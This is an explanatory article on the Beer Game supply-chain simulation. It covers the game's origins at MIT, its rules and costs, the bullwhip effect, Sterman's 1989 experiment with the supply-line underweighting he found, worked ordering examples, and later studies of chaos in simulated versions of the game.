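# The Beer Game: the bullwhip effect, Sterman's 1989 experiment, and its use as a test of coordination among agents

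## The rules of the game and the effect it shows

The Beer Game, or Beer Distribution Game, is a role-playing simulation of a supply chain. A team of four players runs the supply chain of one brewery. A retailer sells beer to customers, a wholesaler supplies the retailer, a distributor supplies the wholesaler, and a factory brews the beer. Each of these positions is called a stage. Goods move downstream, towards the customer, and orders move upstream, towards the factory. Each player's only decision each week is how many cases to order from the next stage up or, for the factory player, how many to brew. The team tries to keep its total cost low.

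Business schools like the game because most teams do badly at it, and in much the same way. Customer demand rises once and then stays constant, yet orders and stocks further up the chain swing widely for the rest of the session. Researchers later used the game in experiments, first with people in the four roles, then with learning algorithms and language models. They did so because, beyond stock control, it tests whether several decision-makers who want the same result can achieve it when each sees only part of the chain.

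### From an appliance factory to a beer board

The Beer Game grew out of a problem with household appliances. In 1956–57 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), talked to managers at General Electric about their factory in Kentucky. It would run three shifts, seven days a week, for a year, and two or three years later half the workforce would be gone. The managers blamed the business cycle but were not entirely convinced by that explanation. Martinez-Moyano (2024), in *History of the Beer Game*, reconstructs what followed from interviews and MIT's internal memos. Forrester ruled a notebook page into columns for employees, production, backlog and inventory, with a row for each week, and calculated each row from the one above. The swings appeared even when market demand was constant. This work was the start of system dynamics, the study of how stocks,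 flows and delays make a system behave over time.

Forrester's group first modelled a chain of three stages and used it in an MIT summer course in 1958. By 1960 the classroom exercise had four stages, and in 1961 Willard Fey drew the first known layout for it, which showed four men at a table, with blue cards for orders and orange cards for shipments. In *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), the book that came out of this work, Forrester observed that a chain of firms, each holding stock and reordering from the next, "seems to amplify small disturbances" in retail sales. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) quotes this passage at the head of a chapter on the subject.

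Fey's players had to hold their stock at 6,000 units while customer demand fell from 1,200 to 1,000. Their decisions carried no costs, unlike in today's game. A 1963 version used smaller numbers (20 units in stock, demand rising from 4 to 6) but kept the same aim. In 1969, according to Martinez-Moyano, John Budden put a price on stock and on unfilled orders and made the lowest total cost the aim. The product became beer in 1973, and the name "Beer Distribution Game" dates from 1984, when John Sterman of MIT wrote a formal protocol for running the game. The 1969 change probably matters most for research, because total cost gives experimenters a single number for comparing a team with other teams or with the best attainable result.

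People still play on the printed board, with chips for cases of beer and paper slips for orders. MIT's business school, Sloan, also offers an online version designed to replicate the table-top game for groups of four to four hundred or more.

### The standard set-up

Every stage starts with 12 cases in stock. Neighbouring stages have two shipping boxes between them, each holding 4 cases, and two order boxes, each holding a slip marked "4". The factory has two production boxes, each holding 4 cases. It has unlimited raw materials and can brew any amount. The chain starts in balance, with 4 cases a week flowing through it.

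Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from week 5 until the end. A deck of cards fixes these purchases in advance, so the players cannot affect them. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working paper behind the best-known experiment with the game, Sterman (1987) explains that he chose a single step because trends, seasons or random noise would be more realistic but would make the players' reactions harder to analyse.

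Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week. Each case of backlog, meaning an order received but not yet filled, costs $1.00 a week. The opening stock of 12 cases costs each stage $6 a week and the team $24. A team's score is its total cost across all four stages and all weeks, and the lowest score wins. In Sterman's sessions, each player put $1 into a pot, and the winning team took the whole pot.

The game leader tells players to expect 50 weeks but stops after about 36. By then the swings are visible, and players who do not know which week is the last have no reason to run down their stock before the end.

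### One week of play

The game leader calls out the steps, and all the players carry them out together:

1. Receive goods. Each player takes the cases from the nearer shipping box into stock and moves the other box's contents one place closer. The factory does the same with its production boxes.
2. Fill orders. The player reads the incoming slip, adds any backlog, and ships that many cases. If the stock is too small, the player ships all of it and the remainder becomes the new backlog.
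3. Record the stock or the backlog on a sheet.
4. Move the order slips one box upstream. The factory starts brewing what its player requested the week before.
5. Decide how much to order, write the number down, and place the slip face down.

Suppose a wholesaler begins the week with no stock and a backlog of 2 cases. Seven cases arrive. The retailer's order is for 8 more, so the wholesaler owes 10, ships 7, and records a backlog of 3, which costs $3 that week. The wholesaler then places its own order, the only step that involves a choice.

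MIT News described a session with business executives in which one wholesaler's backlog grew from 1 case to 3, 5, 10, 23, 34, 41, 51, 61 and 70 in consecutive weeks. At the standard backlog charge, those ten weeks would have cost the wholesaler $299, compared with $60 for holding the opening stock over the same period.

### Who knows what

Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the retailer is not allowed to tell the other players. Everyone else sees the orders placed by the stage directly below, after a delay. Teammates are not allowed to discuss the game, so under the rules they communicate only through the orders they send up the chain and the beer they ship down it.

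In the physical board game, players sit side by side, and Sterman notes that each can see how much beer the other stages hold. Some signalling and groaning is also unavoidable. The players therefore have more information than the written rules suggest, so the board game is an imperfect match for any version that shows each player a private screen.

### Lead time, supply line and the order-up-to rule

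The lead time is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. If a retailer writes an order slip in week 10, the slip moves into the wholesaler's incoming box at the end of week 11. The wholesaler fills the order in week 12, the cases pass through two shipping boxes, and the retailer takes them into stock in week 14, four weeks after ordering. (The 1987 paper gives three weeks in one place and "never less than four weeks" in another, but the steps above take four.) The factory waits three weeks for its own beer. The other stages wait at least four weeks, and longer if their supplier is out of stock.

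A player's supply line is everything the player has ordered but not yet received. It includes order slips on their way up to the supplier, cases on their way down, and whatever the supplier owes from earlier weeks. At the start of the game, every stage except the factory has 16 cases in its supply line, enough for four weeks at 4 cases a week. The same calculation, weekly demand multiplied by the delay in weeks, works for any business. In an example from Sterman, a retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier that takes six weeks to deliver needs 6,000 on order at all times.

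A player who forgets the supply line orders the same missing beer again each week until the first delivery arrives. The order-up-to rule, also called a base-stock policy, avoids this. The player picks a fixed target and each week orders enough to bring stock plus supply line minus backlog up to it:

order = target − (stock + supply line − backlog)

with zero as the smallest possible order. If the wholesaler in the example above has 21 cases on order and a target of 32, the rule gives 32 − (0 + 21 − 3) = 14. A case on order counts exactly as much as a case on the shelf. Sterman credits Andrew Clark and Herbert Scarf with showing, in 1960, that managers should weigh the two equally.

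The target of 32 comes from Sterman's benchmark for human teams. He used simulation to find the lowest-cost settings of a more general ordering formula. With those settings, each player orders 4 cases plus the full difference between 28 (20 at the factory) and the total of its stock and supply line. Adding the 4 to the 28 gives an order-up-to rule with a target of 32, or 24 at the factory. These targets equal 8 cases a week times the lead time, which is four weeks, or three at the factory. When customers buy 8 cases every week, a stage that keeps 32 cases on order can let its stock fall to zero and still fill every order on time.

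Once a player has reached the target, the rule makes them pass demand upstream unchanged. A delivery only moves cases from the supply line to the shelf, so only an order from the player's own customer lowers the total. The next week, the player orders the same amount that customer has just ordered.

### The bullwhip effect

Human players seldom pass demand on unchanged. The bullwhip effect is the increase in the variability of orders at each stage up the supply chain. The name comes from the way a flick of the wrist becomes a large movement at the far end of a whip. It came into use around 1990, when Procter & Gamble noticed the pattern in its orders for nappies. Some writers call it the Forrester effect.

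The usual measure is the variance ratio: the variance of the orders a stage places, divided by the variance of the orders it receives. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Over four weeks, for instance:

- Customers order 4, 6, 4 and 6 cases from the retailer: mean 5, variance 1.
- The retailer orders 3, 7, 3 and 7 from the wholesaler: mean 5, variance 4.
- The retailer's variance ratio is 4 ÷ 1 = 4.

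A ratio above 1 means amplification. The ratios multiply along the chain because each stage receives the orders that the previous stage places. If each of four stages doubles the variance, the variance at the factory is sixteen times that of customer demand. In the human games that Sterman analysed, variance rose from 1.6 in customer demand to an average of 72 in the factory's orders, a factor of 45.

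A player can have a low variance ratio and still perform badly. If a retailer keeps ordering 4 cases a week after customer demand rises to 8, its orders do not vary, so its variance ratio is zero, but its backlog grows by 4 cases every week once the opening stock runs out. Cost and the variance ratio measure different failures, so a study that reports only one of them leaves out part of what happened.

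Not all amplification is a mistake. When demand jumps, stock falls before new goods can arrive, and a firm must temporarily order more than it sells to rebuild it. Sterman simulated a single manufacturer that fully accounts for its supply line and faces a lasting 20% rise in orders. The firm's production starts climbed to more than 42% above their old level about four weeks after the change, then settled at the new rate without oscillating. Sterman concludes that amplification is unavoidable but oscillation can be avoided. That seems right for a firm whose desired stock grows with its sales, as this one's did. In the Beer Game, the opening stock of 12 cases is more than a well-run chain needs under steady demand, so a team can cover much of the adjustment by letting stock run down. The huge orders that real teams send to the factory therefore need another explanation.

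### Why a shared goal is not enough

The team is scored only on its total cost, so no player gains by shifting costs onto a neighbour. The market is also far simpler than a real one. Each stage has one supplier and one customer, prices never change, no supplier offers bulk discounts, and no machine breaks down. One person who could see the whole board and place all four orders would face only a problem of arithmetic and forecasting.

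The game is difficult because the decision is divided among the players. Sterman points out that although everyone wants the lowest total cost, the players have no process for planning together, so each falls back on the smaller task of managing their own stock. But a good order at one stage depends on how the other stages behave. The order slip shows only a quantity, so a wholesaler whose incoming order jumps from 4 cases to 12 can't tell why. Customers may have permanently tripled their purchases. The retailer may be refilling an empty shelf, in which case the next order will be smaller. Or the retailer may have lost track of beer already on the way and ordered it twice. The first explanation calls for a lasting increase in the wholesaler's own orders, while the others call for little or none.

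A player may have the same doubt about the stages upstream. A target of 32 works if the distributor ships on time, which it can do only if the factory has brewed enough. A player who expects trouble upstream has a sensible reason to order extra, but the distributor can't tell the extra order from new demand. A factory shortage can also raise costs for the whole team, because a single missing case can sit in the backlog of all four stages at once and cost $4 a week. A player who knows the order-up-to rule and believes in it may therefore still hesitate to follow it without some assurance that the other three are doing the same.

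## Sterman's 1989 experiment and the ordering rule he fitted

Under the order-up-to rule, a player counts a case on order the same as a case in stock. In John Sterman's experiment, the average player gave a case on order only about a third of that weight, and this habit explains much of the swings. Sterman published the experiment in the journal *Management Science* in 1989, two years after circulating it as a working paper. Both versions report the same costs, benchmark settings and average estimates. His 2015 chapter presents some results from the same data in a different form.

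### Forty-eight games, eleven of them usable

Over four years Sterman collected the records of 48 games with 192 players. The players were MIT students (from undergraduates to doctoral candidates), executives from various firms attending short courses, and senior executives of a large computer company. They played the standard game. For the first few weeks they were told to order 4 cases a week while they learned the mechanics, and from week 4 they could order any amount.

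The players kept their own records by hand and made mistakes. Sterman checked these records against a computer model of the game and dropped every game in which the records for any of the four stages were off by more than a few cases for more than a few weeks. Only 11 games passed, which left 44 players.

Excluding so many games biased the sample slightly. The games with the largest swings and highest costs were slightly more likely to contain accounting errors, so the remaining teams were somewhat better than average. Sterman argues that this only strengthens his conclusions, and he is right about the conclusion that teams do badly. But the sample's averages may not represent the typical player, because people who keep careful records may also keep better track of what they have ordered.

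### What the teams did

The average team spent $2,028, about ten times Sterman's benchmark of $204, which is the cost for a team that follows a well-chosen ordering rule. Holding the opening stock for 36 weeks would cost a team $864.

These are the averages over the 11 games:

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
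| Benchmark cost | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Lowest stock, net of backlog | – | −25 | −46 | −45 | −23 |
| Highest stock | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |

The games followed much the same course. The retailer's stock ran down first, then the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players raised their orders as their stocks ran out. The worst backlog averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. Then more beer arrived than anyone could sell. Stocks peaked at an average of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30, and players cut their orders sharply.

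Sterman describes this as a cycle with an average period of 21 weeks (20 to 25 weeks in the 2015 chapter). A 36-week game is long enough for only one full cycle, so the figure measures how long a stage typically took to return to its opening stock and is not evidence that the cycle repeats at regular intervals.

The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. Sterman also measures amplification by comparing changes in orders. Customer orders rose by 4 cases, from 4 to 8, while factory orders rose by 28, from 4 to a peak of 32, or seven times as much. In his 2015 chapter, Sterman gives the figure as "a factor of four", which equals the peak of 32 divided by the new demand of 8.

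Retailers could see customer demand, so ignorance of it can't explain why they turned a single step from 4 to 8 into orders that peaked at 15. The average variance of their orders was about 8 times that of the orders they received, compared with 1.6 to 2 times at each of the other positions. The retailers' ratio is partly an artefact, since customer orders vary so little that almost any response looks large beside them. Retailers also had a real reason to order extra once the wholesaler ran short.

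Orders peaked later upstream, in week 16 at the retailer and week 20 at the factory, but retailers and wholesalers peaked within about a week of each other, as did distributors and factories. Sterman suspects that players were looking at their neighbours' stock, which the physical game allows. The factory placed the largest orders yet had the lowest cost of the four positions. Its lead time is shorter and never varies, so it could correct its shortages sooner than the wholesaler or the distributor.

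### An equation for a player's order

The similarity of the games suggested to Sterman that the players were using similar rules of thumb. He proposed one based on anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who use it start from a number that comes easily to mind and then correct it for other considerations. In the Beer Game, the easy number is the order a player expects from their own customer. The player then adds something if stock is below the level they want, and something more if too little is on order:

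order = forecast + α × (desired stock − stock) + α<sub>SL</sub> × (desired supply line − supply line)

Sterman assumed that each player's two desired levels stay fixed during the game. He could then collect the terms into a shorter formula:

O = max(0, Le + α(S′ − S − βSL))

- O is the order the player places. Taking the larger of zero and the result keeps it from going negative.
- Le is the forecast of the next incoming order. (The L stands for "loss", since each incoming order takes cases out of stock.)
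- S is stock minus backlog, and SL is the supply line.
- α is the fraction of any shortfall that the player tries to make up in one week. A player with α = 1 orders all of it at once.
- β is the weight of a case on order relative to a case in stock, that is, α<sub>SL</sub> divided by α.
- S′ is the desired stock plus β times the desired supply line.

The forecast has its own equation:

Le this week = θ × (last order received) + (1 − θ) × (Le last week)

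With θ = 1, the player expects the next order to equal the last one, while with θ = 0 the forecast never changes. For values in between, the forecast moves part of the way toward each new order. For example, a player with θ = 0.36 who has been expecting 4 cases and receives an order for 8 now expects 0.36 × 8 + 0.64 × 4 = 5.44 cases.

The order-up-to rule is the special case in which α and β are both 1 and the forecast stays constant. A player with β = 0 ignores orders that have not yet arrived. Sterman compares this player to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the table is still empty. He expected most players to fall between these extremes, since the supply line costs nothing in the week's accounts and is harder to see than the beer on the shelf.

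### How well the rule fits

For each of the 44 players, Sterman searched for the values of θ, α, β and S′ that minimized the sum of squared differences between the rule's orders and the player's own. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variance in a player's orders (the mean R²). The median was 76%, and the range was 10% to 98%, with six players below 50%.

The average estimates were θ = 0.36, α = 0.26, β = 0.34 and S′ = 17. A player with these values cuts the next order by about a quarter of a case for each extra case in stock, but by less than a tenth of a case for each extra case on order.

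This is supply-line underweighting, the experiment's best-known finding. In the 1987 paper Sterman says that only five players (11%) took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account, and in 2015 he says that only 25% took more than half. Both figures fit the same table of estimates, where 11 players have a β above 0.5 and five of those are above two-thirds. Nine players have a β of exactly zero. For four others β, the relative weight of the supply line, is undefined because their α is zero, meaning that their orders did not respond to stock. The mean of 0.34 is therefore an average over the remaining 40 players.

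The other estimates are less solid. Two-thirds of the θ values are not statistically distinguishable from zero, mostly because incoming orders varied too little to show how players forecast. Retailers, for example, saw the same order of 8 nearly every week. Sterman also tried to split S′ into its two parts by comparing players with different values of β. This gave a desired stock of 13.9 cases, close to the 12 that players start with, and a desired supply line of 8.4. Even at the old demand of 4 a week, a stage with a four-week lead time needs 16 on order, so players seem to have underestimated the delay as well as neglecting orders already placed. But the comparison explained only 9% of the variation in S′, and the estimate of 8.4 is shaky.

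A rule with four adjustable numbers should fit a few dozen orders fairly well, especially when each prediction starts from the player's true stock that week. Sterman therefore also simulated whole games using the values estimated for each team, so that any error carried over into the following weeks. The simulated costs were about 5% lower than the actual ones, because the rule's orders do not vary erratically from week to week as people's do, and they accounted for only 40% of the variation in actual costs across the 44 positions.

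The rule thus describes players' general behavior well, but is less accurate for any one player. Sterman does not assume that players calculate anything like it. In the 2015 chapter, he shows charts of five games and invites readers to pick out the one that is a simulation, run with the average parameter values and a little random noise.

### Where the benchmark comes from

The game has too many interacting quantities for an exact solution, so Sterman searched for his benchmark by simulation. To keep the search manageable, he gave all four stages the same settings, except for a lower S′ at the factory. The order-up-to rule with a target of 32 had the lowest cost. In his formula, this rule has θ = 0, α = 1, β = 1 and S′ = 28.

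A policy of some other form might do better, so $204 is an upper limit on the lowest possible cost. Sterman adds that the simulated players have no more information than the real ones. That is true during play, but the search that chose their settings used the whole demand sequence. A target of 32 is right for customers who will settle at 8 cases a week, which no player can know in the first weeks of the game. At the first decision, a retailer has 12 cases in stock and another 12 already on order, so the benchmark rule orders 32 − 24 = 8 cases while customers are still buying 4.

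The value θ = 0 comes from the same hindsight. Because the target already allows for the higher demand, the forecast doesn't need to change.

The rules of the game also provide a comparison that doesn't depend on hindsight. Suppose every player ignores their stock and copies the last order received. When demand rises, each stage except the factory waits four weeks for larger deliveries. It loses 4 cases a week, 16 in all, from an opening stock of 12, which leaves a backlog of 4. Each stage's shortage also passes down to the stages below it, so the distributor ends up with a permanent backlog of 4 cases, the wholesaler 8 and the retailer 12. Over 36 weeks, this team pays $792, almost four times the benchmark. The human teams on average paid about two and a half times as much as this team.

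The benchmark settings are also meant for games in which all four players use them. Edali and Yasarcan, in *Results of a Beer Game Experiment*, simulated 520-week games in which one player used α = 1 and β = 1 while the other three used Sterman's average values. When the wholesaler was that player, the team's cost was $34,685, compared with $7,320 when the wholesaler used settings chosen to suit those partners (α = 0.09, β = 0.07). A player may therefore have reason to want some assurance about the other three before following the order-up-to rule.

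### Two factories

Sterman uses two of the 44 players to show what β does. The factory player on team Grizzly had β = 0 and α = 0.65, so each week the player ordered about two-thirds of any shortfall in stock and ignored the beer already brewing. Brewing takes three weeks, so the player ordered 65% of the same shortfall three times before the first order arrived, for a total of nearly twice the shortfall.

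Around week 15, the Grizzly distributor began to order much more, eventually 20 cases a week instead of 4. The factory's stock ran out, and its orders climbed to 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19, when its backlog peaked. When that beer arrived, the factory's stock rose to 69 cases just as the distributor, which also had too much, cut its orders to an average of 5 cases a week. The factory finished the game with a full warehouse and few orders. The distributor's orders had risen by 16 cases and the factory's by 46, an amplification of 2.9.

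The factory player in the Suds team had a harder customer, a distributor whose orders peaked at 50 cases in week 20. But the player had an α of 0.35 and a β of 1.05, so they took full account of the supply line. The factory's orders peaked and began to fall before its backlog was at its worst, because enough beer was already on the way. Its orders rose only 85% as much as the distributor's, so the factory reduced the swing in orders passing up the chain.

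The Suds player also corrected shortfalls about half as fast as the Grizzly player, and slower correction by itself leads to smaller orders, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of β. Isolating it requires holding everything else constant.

### The same mistake worked by hand

In a simple example, a single stage receives its goods three weeks after ordering them, from a supplier who never runs out. It has 12 cases in stock. Demand has been 4 cases a week and jumps to 8 in week 1. The player's forecast equals the last order received, so it is correct from week 1 on. The value of α is 0.5.

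Suppose a player ignores the supply line (β = 0) and wants 12 cases in stock (S′ = 12). In week 1, 4 cases arrive and 8 go out, so stock falls to 8. The player orders 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 10. In week 2, another 4 arrive and 8 go out, so stock falls to 4. The player doesn't count the 10 cases ordered in week 1, and orders 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 12. In week 3, stock falls to zero and the player orders 14.

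By comparison, a player who counts the supply line in full (β = 1) had 12 cases in stock before the jump and 8 on order at the moment of ordering, so S′ = 20 keeps the stage in balance. In week 1 stock is 8 and the supply line is 8, so the player orders 8 + 0.5 × (20 − 16) = 10, the same as before. In week 2 stock is 4, but the supply line has grown to 14, so the order is only 8 + 0.5 × (20 − 18) = 9.

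The table follows both players for eight weeks. It adds a third, who also counts the supply line in full but raises S′ to 28 as soon as demand jumps, in order to get back to 12 cases in stock. (Keeping up with sales of 8 a week takes 16 on order at the moment of ordering, and 16 + 12 = 28.)

| Week | Order (β = 0, S′ = 12) | Stock | Order (β = 1, S′ = 20) | Stock | Order (β = 1, S′ = 28) | Stock |
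|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 2 | 8.25 | 2 | 8.75 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 8.13 | 3 | 8.38 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 8.06 | 3.5 | 8.19 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 17 | 8.03 | 3.75 | 8.09 | 11.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 8.02 | 3.88 | 8.05 | 11.63 |

With β = 0, stock overshoots to 20 cases, falls to 6 in week 14 and climbs past 16 in week 19. The swings shrink slowly. With β = 1, orders settle within a few weeks and stock never overshoots.

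By week 3, the first player has already ordered enough. The orders total 10 + 12 + 14 = 36 cases, and customers will buy 24 in the three weeks when those goods arrive, leaving exactly the 12 needed to refill the shelf. But the shelf is still empty, so the player orders 5 extra cases in week 4 and 3 more in week 5, overshooting by 8 cases.

### What the delay forces on a player and what it does not

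Each of the three players loses 12 cases at the start, because whatever they order in week 1 arrives in week 4, and until then 4 cases come in each week and 8 go out. To get those 12 cases back, a player must at some point order 12 more than customers buy, so the supplier sees a bigger jump than the one in customer demand.

Good judgment does not remove this amplification. The third player makes no mistakes and still orders 14 cases in the first week, the same peak as the player who ignores the supply line. However, the third player avoids the surplus stock and the collapse in orders that come later in the cycle.

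The player can avoid amplification only by not replacing the lost stock. A stage that accepts having no stock can order 8 cases every week from the start. The second player in the table recovers only part of the stock, settling at 4 cases, and so needs only 4 extra cases in total. Sterman's claim that amplification is unavoidable therefore holds only for a firm that wants to rebuild its stock after a surprise rise in demand.

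Delay also forces a lag, because no order can raise deliveries before week 4 in this example. The two players who count the supply line place their largest orders immediately, but only because their forecast adjusts immediately, which is unrealistic. Sterman's simulated manufacturer, which faces a 20% rise in orders, revises its forecast gradually and needs eight weeks to make its product. Its production took more than six weeks to overtake shipments and peaked about a quarter of a year after orders rose. In a chain, each order slip also takes time to reach the next stage, so the surge arrives later at stages further upstream.

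Oscillation requires a delay and a decision-maker who at least partly ignores it and keeps correcting a shortfall after enough stock is on the way to fix it. Edali and Yasarcan explain that with β = 1, stock and supply line behave as a single stock, which can't oscillate. An order raises this total as soon as the player places it, so the player is controlling a quantity that responds without delay, even though inventory on hand changes only when the order arrives.

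People often fail to see that production must rise above orders for a time after demand increases. Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney devised a paper exercise about a factory that sells 10,000 units a week, wants to hold 50,000 in stock, and needs four weeks to change its output. Orders rise by 10% without warning. The factory loses 4,000 units from stock before its output can change, and must later make 4,000 extra to replace them. Sterman reports that of 225 graduate students at MIT's business school, only 44% drew production rising above orders at any point. Most of the others drew it climbing to the new level of orders and staying there, which would never replace the lost stock.

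Students did worse when they were asked to draw the stock as well as production. Of those students, 23% drew the overshoot, compared with 63% of those who drew production alone. In all, 89% drew a path in which the units did not add up.

### A mistake that does not need teammates

The estimate β = 0.34 might result from dividing the decision among players, since a player who doubts the supplier has some reason to give less weight to beer that has been ordered but not yet received.

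*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reports another experiment, in which 49 people, including students, economists and several company presidents, each played alone at a computer. Each player managed investment for an economy's entire capital-goods industry and had to match capacity to demand. The screen always showed every quantity in the system, including the capacity on order, and there was no time limit. Outside demand rose once, from 450 units to 500, and then stayed there.

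The best possible score was 19, and lower scores were better. Players averaged 591, or 432 without one extreme case, and only four brought the system back into balance before the end. A rule of the same form as the Beer Game rule accounted for 85% of the variance in their orders. Many again gave the supply line too little weight, and its estimated effect on orders was statistically significant in only 22 of the 49 cases.

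These players had no partners to distrust and no hidden information, so some of the loss in the Beer Game is probably individual error that would remain even with perfect coordination. The experiment doesn't show how much, because its scores can't be compared with Beer Game scores. In its simulated economy, unlike in the Beer Game, the industry's own orders for capital feed back into the demand it must meet.

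The Beer Game players did not know how customers would behave, so some of their over-ordering could have been sensible caution. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) later told all players the distribution of demand, and the bullwhip effect still occurred.

### What the players thought had happened

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had been buying. Most drew a wave in which demand began at 4 cases, rose to a peak between 12 and 40, and then fell to between 0 and 12. Distributors and factories drew the largest waves, and wholesalers drew smaller ones. Only a small fraction of players drew roughly constant demand.

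Many players were frustrated and said they had felt helpless. Most blamed the customers, who they said had demanded more and more beer and then lost interest just as it arrived. Many were shocked when they learned the true demand, and some refused to believe it.

Sterman calls this an open-loop explanation, because the player sees events as coming from outside and misses the feedback loop through which their own orders later cause shortages and gluts. This criticism is fairer to some players than to others. A factory player received orders that rose and fell, could not see customer demand, and drew a reasonable inference from the order slips. But the sketches are weak evidence of whether that player amplified the swings in orders, and the estimates of β are much better evidence.

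Still, how players explain a bad game shapes what they try next. When Sterman asked how they could do better, many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand. But in the worked example above, the player with β = 0 overshot even with a perfect forecast from the first week. A team that responds to a bad game by working on its forecasts is therefore addressing a lesser problem, and it will see the next bad game as another failure to predict the market.

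### Why experience teaches so little

In the 2015 chapter, Sterman writes that people do learn to allow for some delays. They know how far to turn the tap in their own shower, and most drinkers learn that alcohol takes time to act. In those cases the result is quick, painful and clearly caused by their own decision. A manager who over-orders may wait months for the consequences, by which time much else has changed. In some industries, managers leave the job before they can learn from the results.

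Early life may even teach people to ignore the supply line. Sterman's two-year-old son would ask for juice repeatedly while his father was pouring it, and received one cup. His father was keeping track of the supply line, so ignoring it did the child no harm, whereas a wholesaler who repeats an order ten times gets ten deliveries.

Experience does not correct bad ordering, and Sterman doubts that competition quickly drives out the firms that do it. He points to cycles that have persisted in many industries for decades. Between 1947 and 1987, the standard deviation of US output around its trend was 6.2% for consumer goods and 10% for materials, which are further upstream. These figures show amplification in the economy, but not that managers underweight their supply lines, since firms can amplify orders for other reasons, some of them rational.

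Sterman concedes a weakness in applying the result to business. In the 1987 paper he writes that it is "not credible" that managers forget the goods they have on order. A firm has purchasing records, whereas a Beer Game player has a sheet of paper and a minute to decide. He hypothesizes that the forgetting happens at the level of the market. A property developer knows which of its buildings are under construction but may have only a vague idea of what its competitors have started, and it keeps building while rents are high. Each firm's own β may be 1 while the industry behaves as if β were close to zero. Testing this hypothesis would take data on what real managers know about orders and how much they trust that information.

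## System-dynamics studies that followed

A 36-week game shows only one boom and one bust, so from 1988 researchers ran Sterman's rule on computers for thousands of simulated weeks to see whether the swings would die away. Others kept human players but changed the task, the length of the delays or the kind of person playing.

### Running the rule past week 36

For a single stage, simple algebra shows when the swings die out. Suppose that customers buy the same amount every week, the supplier always ships on time, and the player's forecast is correct. Let x be the amount by which an order exceeds weekly demand, and let L be the lead time in weeks. As long as orders stay above zero, Sterman's rule reduces to

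x this week = (1 − αβ) × (x last week) − α(1 − β) × (x from L weeks ago)

With β = 1 the last term disappears, and any excess shrinks by the fraction α each week without a cycle. With β = 0, every order comes back as a correction L weeks later, and the swings die out only if

α < 2 sin(π / (4L − 2))

The limit on α is 0.62 for the factory, which waits three weeks for beer, and 0.45 for a stage that waits four. If a shortage upstream lengthens the wait to seven weeks, the limit falls to 0.24, slightly below the average of 0.26 among Sterman's players. Even partial attention to the supply line helps a great deal. With a four-week lead time, a player's orders eventually settle if β is above 0.38, even when α = 1.

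Some real players were over the limit, including a factory player Sterman shows with α = 0.8 and β = 0. In the single-stage example used earlier, these values produce an order of 18 cases in week 3, no orders in weeks 7 to 9, and an order of 20 in week 13. After that the swings neither grow nor fade. Orders cycle between zero and about 20 (successive peaks are 20.4, 20.0, 19.7 and 20.2) roughly every ten weeks, while stock moves between 33 cases and a backlog of 3.

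The swings stop growing because a player can't order a negative amount. Mosekilde and Laugesen (2007), in *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model*, trace the complicated behavior of the full four-stage game to limits of this kind. Every relationship in their model is linear, apart from the requirement that quantities can't fall below zero.

With four stages the possibilities multiply. Erik Mosekilde and Erik Larsen reported chaos in the simulated game in 1988. Larsen, Morecroft and Thomsen (1999), in *Complex behaviour in a production–distribution model*, later found four kinds of lasting motion at realistic parameter values:

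- Periodic motion repeats exactly.
- Quasiperiodic motion combines cycles whose lengths never line up, so it never quite repeats but remains predictable.
- In chaotic motion, a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs no longer resemble each other.
- In hyperchaotic motion, such differences grow in more than one independent direction.

Researchers distinguished chaos from hyperchaos using Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly two nearly identical simulation runs diverge. Chaos has one positive exponent, and hyperchaos has at least two.

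In *Coping with Complexity*, Mosekilde, Larsen and Sterman found that the border between parameter values that produce stable behavior and those that produce unstable behavior is a fractal, with detail at every scale. In some regions, an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can produce a different kind of motion. Mosekilde and Laugesen also found places where the model jumps directly from a regular cycle to chaos.

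Mosekilde and colleagues regard their results as direct experimental evidence that real people's decisions can produce chaos, but "direct" seems too strong. A 36-week record with a single cycle is too short to reveal chaos, so the evidence depends on fitting the rule to a player's decisions and then simulating it for much longer than the game lasted. Because the map is so finely divided, a small error in α or β can also change the kind of motion predicted for a player. A safer conclusion is that a single change in demand can set off swings that never end, at parameter values within the range found in human players.

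In *Chaos out of Stiff Models*, Saeed and Bach (1992) objected more broadly that many system dynamics studies had pushed oversimplified models into chaos. They argued that chaotic behavior has practical value only if the model first passes the field's usual tests of realism. The simulated Beer Game is open to this objection because its players never change their four numbers, whereas a manager whose warehouse overflowed every few months for years would presumably change their approach.

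### Longer delays and stronger feedback

If people neglect delays, they should do worse as delays get longer. They should also do worse when feedback is stronger, that is, when their own decisions do more to change the situation they face. Ernst Diehl and Sterman tested both predictions in 1995 with a simpler stock-control task. Performance fell with longer delays and with stronger feedback, according to a review of the field in *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020).

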